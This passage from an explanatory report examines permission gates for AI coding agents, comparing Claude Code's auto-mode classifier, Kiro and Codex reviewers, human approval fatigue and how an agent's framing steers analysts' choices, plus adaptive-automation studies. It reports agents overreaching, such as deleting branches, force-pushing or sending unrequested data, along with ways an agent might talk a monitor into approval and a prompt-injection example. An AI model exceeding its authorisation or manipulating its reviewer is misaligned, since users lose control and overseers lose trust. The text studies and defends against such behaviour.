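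2. **Free actions.** Claude Code runs read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for a few protected locations. The programmer can review the edits afterwards, since version control keeps the earlier text. The request to list the branches goes through here.
3. **The classifier.** Everything else goes to the second model, which allows or blocks it. The deletion ends up here.

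The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except reads and searches. It doesn't receive the agent's remarks or the results of the tool calls. Anthropic left out the remarks so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. In tests, adding both the remarks and the results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

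This design means that the classifier can't check facts the agent has looked up. For example, the list of branches shows which ones contain only merged work, but the classifier never gets the list. It also blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value came from earlier output. The agent has to write out the path, or the user has to name it. Anthropic makes one exception, in which Claude Code itself checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them and tells the classifier whether there are any.

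Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the order in which the classifier applies its own rules:

- Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending private data outside. A user who really wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.
- Soft-deny rules block destructive actions such as force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a branch.
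- Allow rules make exceptions to the soft-deny rules.
- The user's explicit intent overrides any soft block that remains, but only if a message specifically describes the exact action.

Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" therefore doesn't authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. In the branches example, the programmer didn't name any branches or mention the server, so the classifier should block the deletion. If a second message names the ten branches, the classifier should allow it.

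The classifier also treats a limit such as "don't push" as a reason to block until the user lifts it. The agent can't lift it by deciding that a condition has been met. But Anthropic warns that compaction can remove such limits, because the classifier rereads them from the conversation at each check. Yue suspected that this happened in the OpenClaw case. Compaction can't remove an ask or deny rule in the settings, because the rule doesn't depend on the conversation.

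Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, though the agent still asks when the request requires it. A user who switches to auto mode to avoid permission prompts may therefore also get fewer useful questions.

### What the classifier gets wrong

The classifier works in two stages to limit computation and false alarms. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second stage reviews only the blocked actions, reasoning about the same material, and may overturn those blocks. It can therefore reduce false blocks, but it can also add misses by overturning correct ones.

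In March 2026 Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overreach from its own sessions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare overreach is. In the earlier example, a good deletion gains 10 and a bad one loses 20. If 30% of the deletions are bad, the first stage alone gains 5.01 per deletion compared with no gate, and the two stages together gain 4.95. If only 1% are bad, the first stage alone loses 0.65 because it stops so many good deletions, while the two stages together gain 0.13. Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so the second stage is probably worth the extra misses.

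The 17% figure is uncertain because nine misses in 52 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 cases or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, which may make the results look better than they would on new ones. Since then the company has moved the classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and added many block rules, so the current rate could well be lower.

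In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as consent to a force-push. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. The command itself often shows whether an action is dangerous, but judging consent depends on how broadly to interpret a loosely worded request, and people disagree about that too. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asked an agent to send someone the dates of some performances, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket types. A human judge called this overreach, but the AI judge did not.

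Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that was worth its side effects. It describes the classifier as clearly better for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. It later compared the classifier with human reviewers in a trial described in the next section.

### Blocking without stopping

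When an action is blocked, the agent gets the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The session continues without a prompt. The agent might list the ten branches for the programmer instead of deleting them.

If every false block stopped the work, even a false-block rate of 0.4% would be a serious nuisance. Assuming errors are independent, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block, so more than half of such sessions would halt unnecessarily. In practice, a false block usually requires only one retry.

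A blocked agent may keep trying, so Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves a prompted action. Anthropic's original design ended unattended sessions at this point because there was no one to prompt. In the version Anthropic documented in September 2026, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

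### Kiro and Codex

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a setting in Amazon's coding agent that applies the user's own rules first and has a language model review whatever they don't cover. The model runs actions it judges safe and blocks those it judges unsafe. When it can't decide, it asks the user, an option Claude Code's classifier doesn't have.

In one week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. Of the actions it reviewed, the model blocked fewer than 1% and sent about 2% to the user, or roughly 0.6% of all actions. In an earlier sample, Kiro had asked before 15.8% of tool calls, though the two samples came from different groups of sessions. Giri and Raina's figures show that the new setting interrupts people far less often, but they give no error rates, so we don't know how many of the allowed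 actions users would have refused.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox, a limit enforced by the operating system on what a program can reach. By default, Codex can change files in the project folder but can't use the network. Actions within those limits run without review. Anything outside them needs approval, and under a setting described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the request goes to a second agent instead of the user. Deleting a branch needs approval whether the branch is on the shared server, which Codex can't reach without the network, or local, because Codex keeps the folder that holds the project's local branches read-only. But Codex can delete the only copy of a draft in the project folder without review.

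| | Claude Code, auto mode | Kiro, "Approve for me" | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, project edits, actions a rule allows | Actions a rule allows | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| Reviewer's options | Allow, block | Allow, block, ask the user | Allow, block |
| Agent loses its automatic reviews after | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 steps in a row with a block | 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
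| What happens then | Prompts the user | Prompts the user, with the reason | Ends the current turn |

Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's. It gets the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, and it can run read-only checks, so it could confirm that a branch is merged. The agent's messages could also mislead it, which is why Anthropic withholds them from Claude Code's reviewer.

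*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In manual mode, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of a set of synthetic overreach cases. Anthropic's classifier caught 83%, but its cases were real, so the two rates don't show which gate is better.

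If the reviewer denies an action the user wants, the user can approve one retry of that action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which may deny it again if OpenAI's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Predicting the user's answer

The reviewers in these products mainly judge whether an action is safe and whether the user's words authorize it. Another approach is to predict how a particular user would answer a permission prompt. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to personal data, such as whether a travel-booking tool may have the user's date of birth. In the study, 205 people imagined training a personal assistant and decided what it could share in a range of situations. Each person's choices were fairly consistent within a given context and often similar to other people's.

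Their predictor uses both patterns. A language model reads a user's past decisions as examples, and a second method looks at what people with similar preferences chose. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% with no record of the user's past decisions, and a record from one to four requests improved it by 10.8%. When the predictor answered only if it was highly confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but a substantial part of the decisions went unpredicted. A gate could use the predictor as Kiro uses its reviewer, settling the confident cases and asking about the others.

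An accuracy of 85.1% means about one decision in seven is wrong, which is too many for actions that can't be undone, such as giving a tool someone's medical records. The participants' own choices were also an imperfect guide, because they often gave too much or too little access for what they wanted. Even a correct prediction that the user would say yes can count as authorisation only if the user has agreed to let the predictor decide.

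### Gates as thresholds fixed in advance

Horvitz's rule can describe these gates if p is the probability that the user has authorised the action. The threshold is still the harm of a wrong action divided by the sum of harm and benefit. Designers sort actions by how severe and how reversible the damage would be, which fixes the threshold for each class in advance, so the gate doesn't calculate it for each tool call.

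OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* has four such classes. OpenAI attaches no numbers to them, but it is easy to see how numbers would produce its rules. In this table the benefit of an authorised action is always 1 and the harms are invented:

| Risk | Harm if unauthorised | Threshold | Codex's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.05 | May proceed |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.20 | May proceed |
| High | 19 | 0.95 | Needs enough authorisation from the user |
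| Critical | – | None | Denied |

Suppose "clean up old branches" makes it 60% likely that the user has authorised deleting a certain remote branch, and a message naming the branch makes it 99% likely. Deletion is a high-risk action, so only the second message passes the threshold. Claude Code achieves the same effect by requiring a specific instruction before it lifts a soft block. The critical class has no threshold. Like Claude Code's hard-deny rules, it is a constraint of the kind that Tang and colleagues recommend.

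A good reason to set thresholds outside the agent is that agents can be insensitive to the harm their actions might cause. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, hints about how far the damage could spread barely changed what agents did, and the agents tested by Zhang and colleagues overstepped about as often when doing so caused harm as when it didn't. Fixed rules make up for this, and people can read them before anything goes wrong.

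Permission gates with fixed rules treat all actions of the same class alike, even when the risks differ. Force-pushing to a branch that only one person uses may do no damage, but Claude Code blocks it by default like any other force-push. Finer classes would help, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* points out that the classification then becomes a burden to maintain. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) instead trains a separate controller to estimate the expected utility of each kind of step, such as asking the user or making a change that can be undone. The estimate includes a separate term for the probability that an irreversible action goes through without the authorisation it needs. The controller can adapt to each case, but it gives up the fixed rules that a user could inspect.

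Sorting by severity also lets harmless overreach through. Of the overreach that Zhang and colleagues observed, 36.6% came from tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm. In one of their examples, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete and finds that the agent has already dealt with some of them. She has lost nothing important, so a gate that checks only for serious damage would not stop the agent. But participants in the study by Oh and colleagues lost trust in an agent that went further than they wanted, even when its work was correct.

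## How well people answer when an agent asks

Even with automatic review, Kiro asks the user when its reviewer can't decide, and Claude Code goes back to permission prompts after repeated blocks. Asking the user makes the work safer only if users refuse the actions that should not run. In August 2026, Anthropic published a measurement of the share of bad actions that people stop when supervising a coding agent, which is d in the formula for an imperfect reviewer.

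### The planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

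Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. The permission classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Those figures fix the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, shown in the right-hand column. Having a person check those commands would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

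Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. People call this approval fatigue, a decline in attention from answering many permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap, so part of the decline could come from differences between testers with short and long sessions. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

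### How far to trust the 13.6%

With more than a thousand testers, chance could move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear whether the figure applies to people at work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have approved commands that they would refuse on their employer's database. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

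The planted commands were also an easy case for the classifier, because they were clearly dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier test on real cases of overreach, the classifier missed 17%, mostly because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. Users know what they agreed to, so people may do better relative to the classifier on such cases than on planted commands.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and published the trial in the announcement that made auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about that announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the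 agent in material it reads. In Willison's example, a software package tells the agent to fetch some files with a malicious program. The command looks routine, so Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. A person reading the same command in a permission prompt would also be unlikely to spot the danger.

Anthropic's announcement provides some of the outside evidence called for. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Anthropic worked with Apollo on the first evaluation and commissioned the second, so neither is fully independent. Neither company tested how well people answer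 prompts.

Anthropic also studied real-world sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is in the same direction as in the trial, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier things.

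Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the trial's results if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows what to look for. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check a simulated agent's work, the participants found the error in 35 of 40 trials (87.5%). Those participants were there to look for errors, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task.

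### What such an answer is worth

The earlier deletion gains 10 if it is good and loses 20 if it is bad. If it is good with probability 0.7, asking adds 6d before the loss from interrupting the user, where d is the chance that the user catches a bad deletion. With d at 13.6%, asking adds about 0.8, compared with 6 if the user caught every bad deletion. If the deletion is good with probability 0.6, asking adds 8d − 2.

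| Reviewer | Share of bad actions stopped | Good with probability 0.7 | Good with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Classifier | 89% | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Testers, average | 13.6% | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.3 | −1.6 |

If the loss from an interruption is 1, asking testers like these about the first deletion is barely worthwhile at the start of a session and not worthwhile later. Asking about the second deletion is harmful throughout the session, because it helps only if the user stops more than a quarter of the bad deletions.

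The table's figures depend on the reviewer approving every good action and on all the numbers from the trial carrying over to branches. A programmer may be better at telling which branches matter than a tester is at judging a strange command, which would raise d. If the user also refuses 3% of the good deletions, the 0.8 falls to 0.6.

Horvitz's rule values each question on its own, so it leaves out the loss from approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks fifty routine questions and then asks about the deletion. The routine questions interrupt the user fifty times and, if the testers' decline is typical, also reduce the value of the last question from 1.0 to 0.3. An agent can therefore make its important questions more useful by dropping trivial ones.

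### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Giri and Raina report that Kiro users approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample from inside Amazon. Anthropic takes its own figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts and 30 are for actions the user doesn't want. An attentive user refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A user who ignores the text and clicks "no" at random 3% of the time also approves about 97%, but stops only about one of the 30 unwanted actions. Telling the two users apart requires knowing which actions are bad, which is why the vendor planted a command.

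Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, which suggests that the testers were paying some attention. After 50 prompts, the testers' refusal rate was 5%, not much above the rate for ordinary users. The comparison is rough because the two sources covered different people and tasks.

The approval rates also show that prompts rarely change what happens. Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls, and users refused 2.9% of those requests, or about one tool call in 220. Giri and Raina argue that prompts "only add value when the decision is real".

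Many users respond by removing the prompts. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions in the same week started with all approvals turned off. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code. People who turn off prompts because most are trivial also lose the important ones, such as a prompt before the agent deletes a colleague's branches.

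### Plans and single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Asking about a plan is therefore far more likely to change what the agent does.

Users may also be better placed to judge plans than permission prompts. In its research on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic describes people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. A plan is mostly about what to build. A permission prompt for a shell command is usually about how, and the user may not understand the command well enough to object. Anthropic also found that knowing the subject helped people get good results from the agent more than coding skill did. A plan also comes before most of the work, when an answer about the goal still has most of its value, as Gulati and colleagues found.

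But the gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because a user may reject a plan over any one of its many decisions. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps and the objections are independent, they will object to at least one step in a 16-step plan about 39% of the time, even if they judge plans and single steps by the same standard. Users who ask for a plan have also chosen to review it, and may reject it just to refine it.

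Either explanation favours asking about plans, because one question replaces many. But we can't tell from either how often people catch a dangerous step inside a plan, since Anthropic planted its commands only in permission prompts. One deletion among 16 reasonable steps could be easy to miss. An agent might therefore show the programmer its plan for cleaning up the branches and still ask separately about the ten that contain unmerged work, which would mean two questions instead of forty.

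### When the agent frames the question

Agents ask some questions that have a wrong answer, such as whether to run a dangerous command, and others on which reasonable people differ, such as which statistical method to use. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention caused.

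Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped its farms and recommend whether to extend or end it. On the way, they faced four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- The analyst could measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost.
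- They could adjust for differences between farms directly or compare changes over time.
- They could assess all the member farms or only the enrolled ones.
- They could weight farms equally or by how much they produced.

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it.

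On the four choices, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other. If no analyst chose an option because the agent favoured the other one, then in about 72% of decisions the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent favoured, and only the other 28% reflected the analyst's own view.

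People's tendency to agree with a recommendation is a particular problem when an agent asks in order to learn their preferences. If the agent recommends yield per hectare and the analyst says yes, the analyst would probably have said yes to the alternative too. The agent has therefore learned little about what the analyst prefers, even though the approval looks like a deliberate decision.

The analysts rarely noticed this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Users' own reports are therefore a poor test of whether they made a decision themselves.

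Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and the agent may have helped overall. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. With AI, the analysts were more accurate on the parts of the work that had right answers, but on the other parts they left their choices to chance.

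The coin flips affected the outcome mostly through the intermediate steps. The agent's leaning on the final recommendation moved it by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the leanings alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If a person reviews only the agent's final proposal, earlier choices may already have settled it.

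The trial has several limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They tested one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. The agent was also told to take a side, which exaggerates the effect if agents are normally neutral, but they don't seem to be. An agent without that instruction chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so analysts at many organisations who use the same model could agree with each other without having considered the alternatives.

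More expertise didn't reliably protect the analysts in the trial, and earlier research without language models found similar results. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a test in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. In another experiment, researchers showed estate agents and students houses with manipulated listing prices. The prices influenced the estate agents' estimates as much as the students', but the estate agents mostly denied it, while the students admitted it.

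How an agent words a question can affect the answer. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to delete old branches, meaning merged ones. The agent writes, "I suggest deleting every branch nobody has touched since spring, because they clutter the list. Shall I go ahead?" The programmer may say yes anyway. "What do you mean by old?" takes more work to answer, but the programmer answers it in their own words. Confirmations put the agent's choice first, so they are a poor way to find out what someone prefers, though they may still catch something the person plainly doesn't want.

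Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or give the best argument for each option. Turner recommends instructing the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial didn't test these remedies, but its results give some reason to combine them. The agent stated its side first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked for alternatives. Asking for the user's view first would at least make people form one. Yet KIberblick reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. If an agent asks for the user's view and then argues for only one option, the user may still adopt the agent's opinion.

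### What waiting costs

Questions also take time, and an agent may have to stop until someone answers. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied this inside the company in October 2026. By August, agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

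Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. In a 100-minute session, that leaves 20 minutes of work. An agent that worked twice as fast would save 10 minutes, while a user who answered twice as fast would save 40. The share of employees' sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

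Permission prompts don't cause all of this waiting. Anthropic's employees use auto mode by default, so most of their agents' actions need no approval. Much of the 80% is probably agents that have finished something and are waiting for a review or the next instruction, and better permission settings wouldn't reduce that part.

The waiting may also matter less than the percentage suggests. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm if nobody needs its result yet. Under the expected-utility rule, the loss from asking depends on what the delay holds up. An overnight wait for permission matters very little when the agent is tidying old branches, but a great deal when it is repairing a failed website.

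People have limited attention for agents' questions. If someone supervises six agents and each asks a question every ten minutes, that person gets 36 questions an hour and passes 50 in less than an hour and a half. By 50 questions, Anthropic's testers were stopping about one dangerous command in twenty.

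## Adaptive versus adaptable automation: what the experiments found

One way to reduce the number of questions people must answer is to shift control for a stretch of work instead of settling each action separately. The machine does part of the job for a while, and then the person takes it back. The person decides when to shift control in adaptable automation, while the system decides in adaptive automation. Human factors researchers have compared the two in simulated cockpits and control rooms and, more recently, at a robot workstation.

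Kaber and Riley, in *Adaptive Automation of a Dynamic Control Task Based on Workload Assessment*, describe a disagreement about who should decide when a person needs help. Some researchers doubt that people can judge this well themselves, because their perceptions and sense of professionalism get in the way. Others worry that a system nobody can override is dangerous whenever it has less information about the situation than the person does. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, add that an operator left to decide may be too busy to notice the need for help in time or to choose the right amount of it.

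### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Workload is how much effort a task requires from the person doing it. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate a task they have just done on scales such as mental demand, effort and frustration. The ratings combine into a score out of 100.

Another measure is how well people do on a second, less important task, such as watching a gauge. The more they miss, the more attention the main task is presumably taking. This avoids relying on people's own reports, but it is misleading if something other than the main task changes how much they look at the gauge.

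Situation awareness, in Mica Endsley's standard definition, means noticing the relevant things around a task, understanding what they mean and predicting what they will do next. Researchers often measure it by blanking the screen and asking people what was on it. Questions about instrument readings test only whether people noticed them, since someone can remember that the oil pressure was low without realising what follows from it.

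### A brain signal or a button

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, ran two experiments with 40 students each. After they dropped those who could not do the tasks adequately, 36 remained in each. The students practised for 20 minutes and then did three 15-minute sessions of several jobs at once, modelled on a pilot's work:

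- **Tracking:** they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a set of cross hairs.
- **Fuel:** they switched pumps on and off to keep two tanks at 2,500 gallons.
- **Monitoring:** they watched four gauges that normally corrected themselves, and pressed a key when a correction failed. For some students 10% of corrections failed, and for the others 35%.
- **Awareness:** after each session the screen went blank, and they reported the readings of five other instruments.

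Only the tracking task switched between manual and automatic. In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity, or EEG. Every two seconds a program calculated an engagement index from the strength of three kinds of brain wave over the last 20 seconds:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta waves are stronger in people who are alert, and alpha and theta waves are stronger in people who are relaxed or drowsy. The program compared the index with the student's own average during practice. To keep engagement steady, it gave students the tracking task when their engagement fell and took it over when their engagement rose.

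In the second experiment, the students decided when to automate the tracking. Pressing the space bar automated it for ten seconds, the average length of an automatic spell in the first experiment, and then it went back to manual.

In each experiment, only half of the students could influence the switching. Each of them was paired with a student in a control group, whose tracking switched at the same moments regardless of what the control student did. Any difference between the two therefore comes from having influence over the automation. The table gives the averages, and lower numbers are better for the two kinds of error and for workload.

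| | EEG group | Its control group | Button group | Its control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Instruments recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

In the first experiment, students whose own EEG drove the switching did not differ significantly on any of these measures from a control group whose switching followed someone else's EEG. The only benefit was for students who, according to a questionnaire, tended to trust automation. These students remembered fewer instrument readings overall than the others (about 55% against 73%), but the gap disappeared when their own EEG drove the switching.

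In the second experiment, the button group had 43% more error on the fuel task than its control group and reported a workload 13 points higher. Both differences were significant. Since the two groups had the same automation, the extra load must have come from deciding when to use it. Pressing the key can't have been much work, because most students automated the tracking only about 7% of the time, which is about six presses in a 15-minute session. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the students in effect had another task, which was watching their own performance for the right moment to press.

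Students who pressed more often also tracked worse and reported a higher workload. Bailey and colleagues think that pressing distracted them, but the students may have pressed more because they were struggling.

In the manuscript of their study, Bailey and colleagues found that the EEG and button groups differed significantly only in workload, which was 58.6 for the EEG group and 73.5 for the button group, a gap of about one standard deviation. The journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), also reports that the EEG group had better awareness of the instruments, but that result is less secure because it was not significant in the manuscript.

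This comparison is between two experiments, and the students in them may have differed. The control groups did nearly the same work in both experiments and reported similar workloads (63.3 and 60.5), which makes it less likely that the students in the second experiment simply found everything harder.

The control groups also weaken the case for the EEG. People whose tracking switched at moments unrelated to their own state reported a workload much closer to the EEG group's than to the button group's. The experiments are therefore fair evidence that taking the decision away from people reduces their workload, but poor evidence that a brain signal is a good basis for that decision. The button was also awkward. A student who wanted a minute's rest from tracking had to press it six times, and Bailey and colleagues accept that longer spells, or spells of the user's choosing, might have worked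 better.

### Which cue the system uses

An adaptive system needs a cue for when to change the automation, and a brain signal is only one option. In 2012, Sauer and colleagues compared two others in a simulated, highly automated process-control task, similar to running a plant. The automation changed in response to particular events for one group and to the operator's performance for another. A third group had adaptable automation, which they changed themselves. The 36 participants trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in noise and partly in quiet.

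None of the three types of automation clearly led to better performance. People with adaptable control managed the system more actively and were more self-confident than people in either adaptive group. People whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, suggests a reason for the last result. People may worry that the system will take over as soon as they falter, and may experience each shift as a correction. An operator about to fix a small slip gets no chance to do so. A shift triggered by an event such as a fault implies no criticism of the operator.

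The workload results don't match those of Bailey and colleagues, whose button group had the higher workload. Sauer's participants had nine times as much training, so they may have learned to decide about automation without much effort. They also ran one largely automated system, whereas Bailey's students had to steer by hand and do several other tasks while deciding whether to press the key. Either difference could explain the conflict, and neither experiment was designed to separate the two explanations.

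In a companion experiment, 60 people used the same simulation with three kinds of control over the level of automation: free, prompted and forced choice. All three reduced the harm that noise did to their work, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Forced choice had a marginal advantage. People can therefore use this control sensibly as conditions change, though the students with the space bar mostly did not use it.

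### Imposing a shift or suggesting it

In a third scheme, between these two, the system proposes a shift and the person decides, which is the closest these experiments come to asking. Kaber and Riley compared it with a system that orders the person to make the shift. Their participants played a game on a simulated radar screen, where they had to eliminate coloured squares moving towards the centre before the squares arrived or collided. In manual control, participants eliminated the squares with a mouse or keyboard. In the automated mode, the person and the computer shared decisions about strategy, and the computer eliminated the squares.

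Participants also watched a gauge and corrected its pointer whenever it left the normal range. Catching over 20% fewer of these deviations than during practice counted as a sign of overload, and the computer then beeped three times and displayed a message to use automation. When their performance on the gauge recovered, it displayed a message to return to manual control. One group had to obey these messages, while the other could treat them as suggestions.

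Both groups did much better on the main game when it was automated. In manual control, the group under orders did significantly better than the group with suggestions. During automation, the group under orders also missed fewer gauge deviations, a sign of lower workload. Kaber and Riley think people with a choice spent effort deciding whether to follow the advice, especially because they often disagreed with it.

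However, the messages appeared on the same screen as the gauge. People who had to obey them had a reason to keep looking there, so they would catch more deviations even if their main task were just as demanding. Kaber and Riley mention this as a cause of the difference during automation. The main test also had only six students, about three in each group, because four of the ten had provided the data for setting the 20% limit. One unusually good player could have changed a group's average a lot.

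In a thesis supervised by Kaber, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) ran a larger version and got a different result. Forty people did a simulated air traffic control task while watching a gauge that again determined when control shifted. Most had automation that helped with either gathering information, analysing it, making decisions or carrying out actions, and a control group had none. Each person did one session in which the computer imposed the shifts and one in which it suggested them.

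During the automated periods, people performed significantly better when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to hurt performance when the automation took over analysis or decisions, because people would have to think about the suggestion during a task that already required thought, but found no evidence of this.

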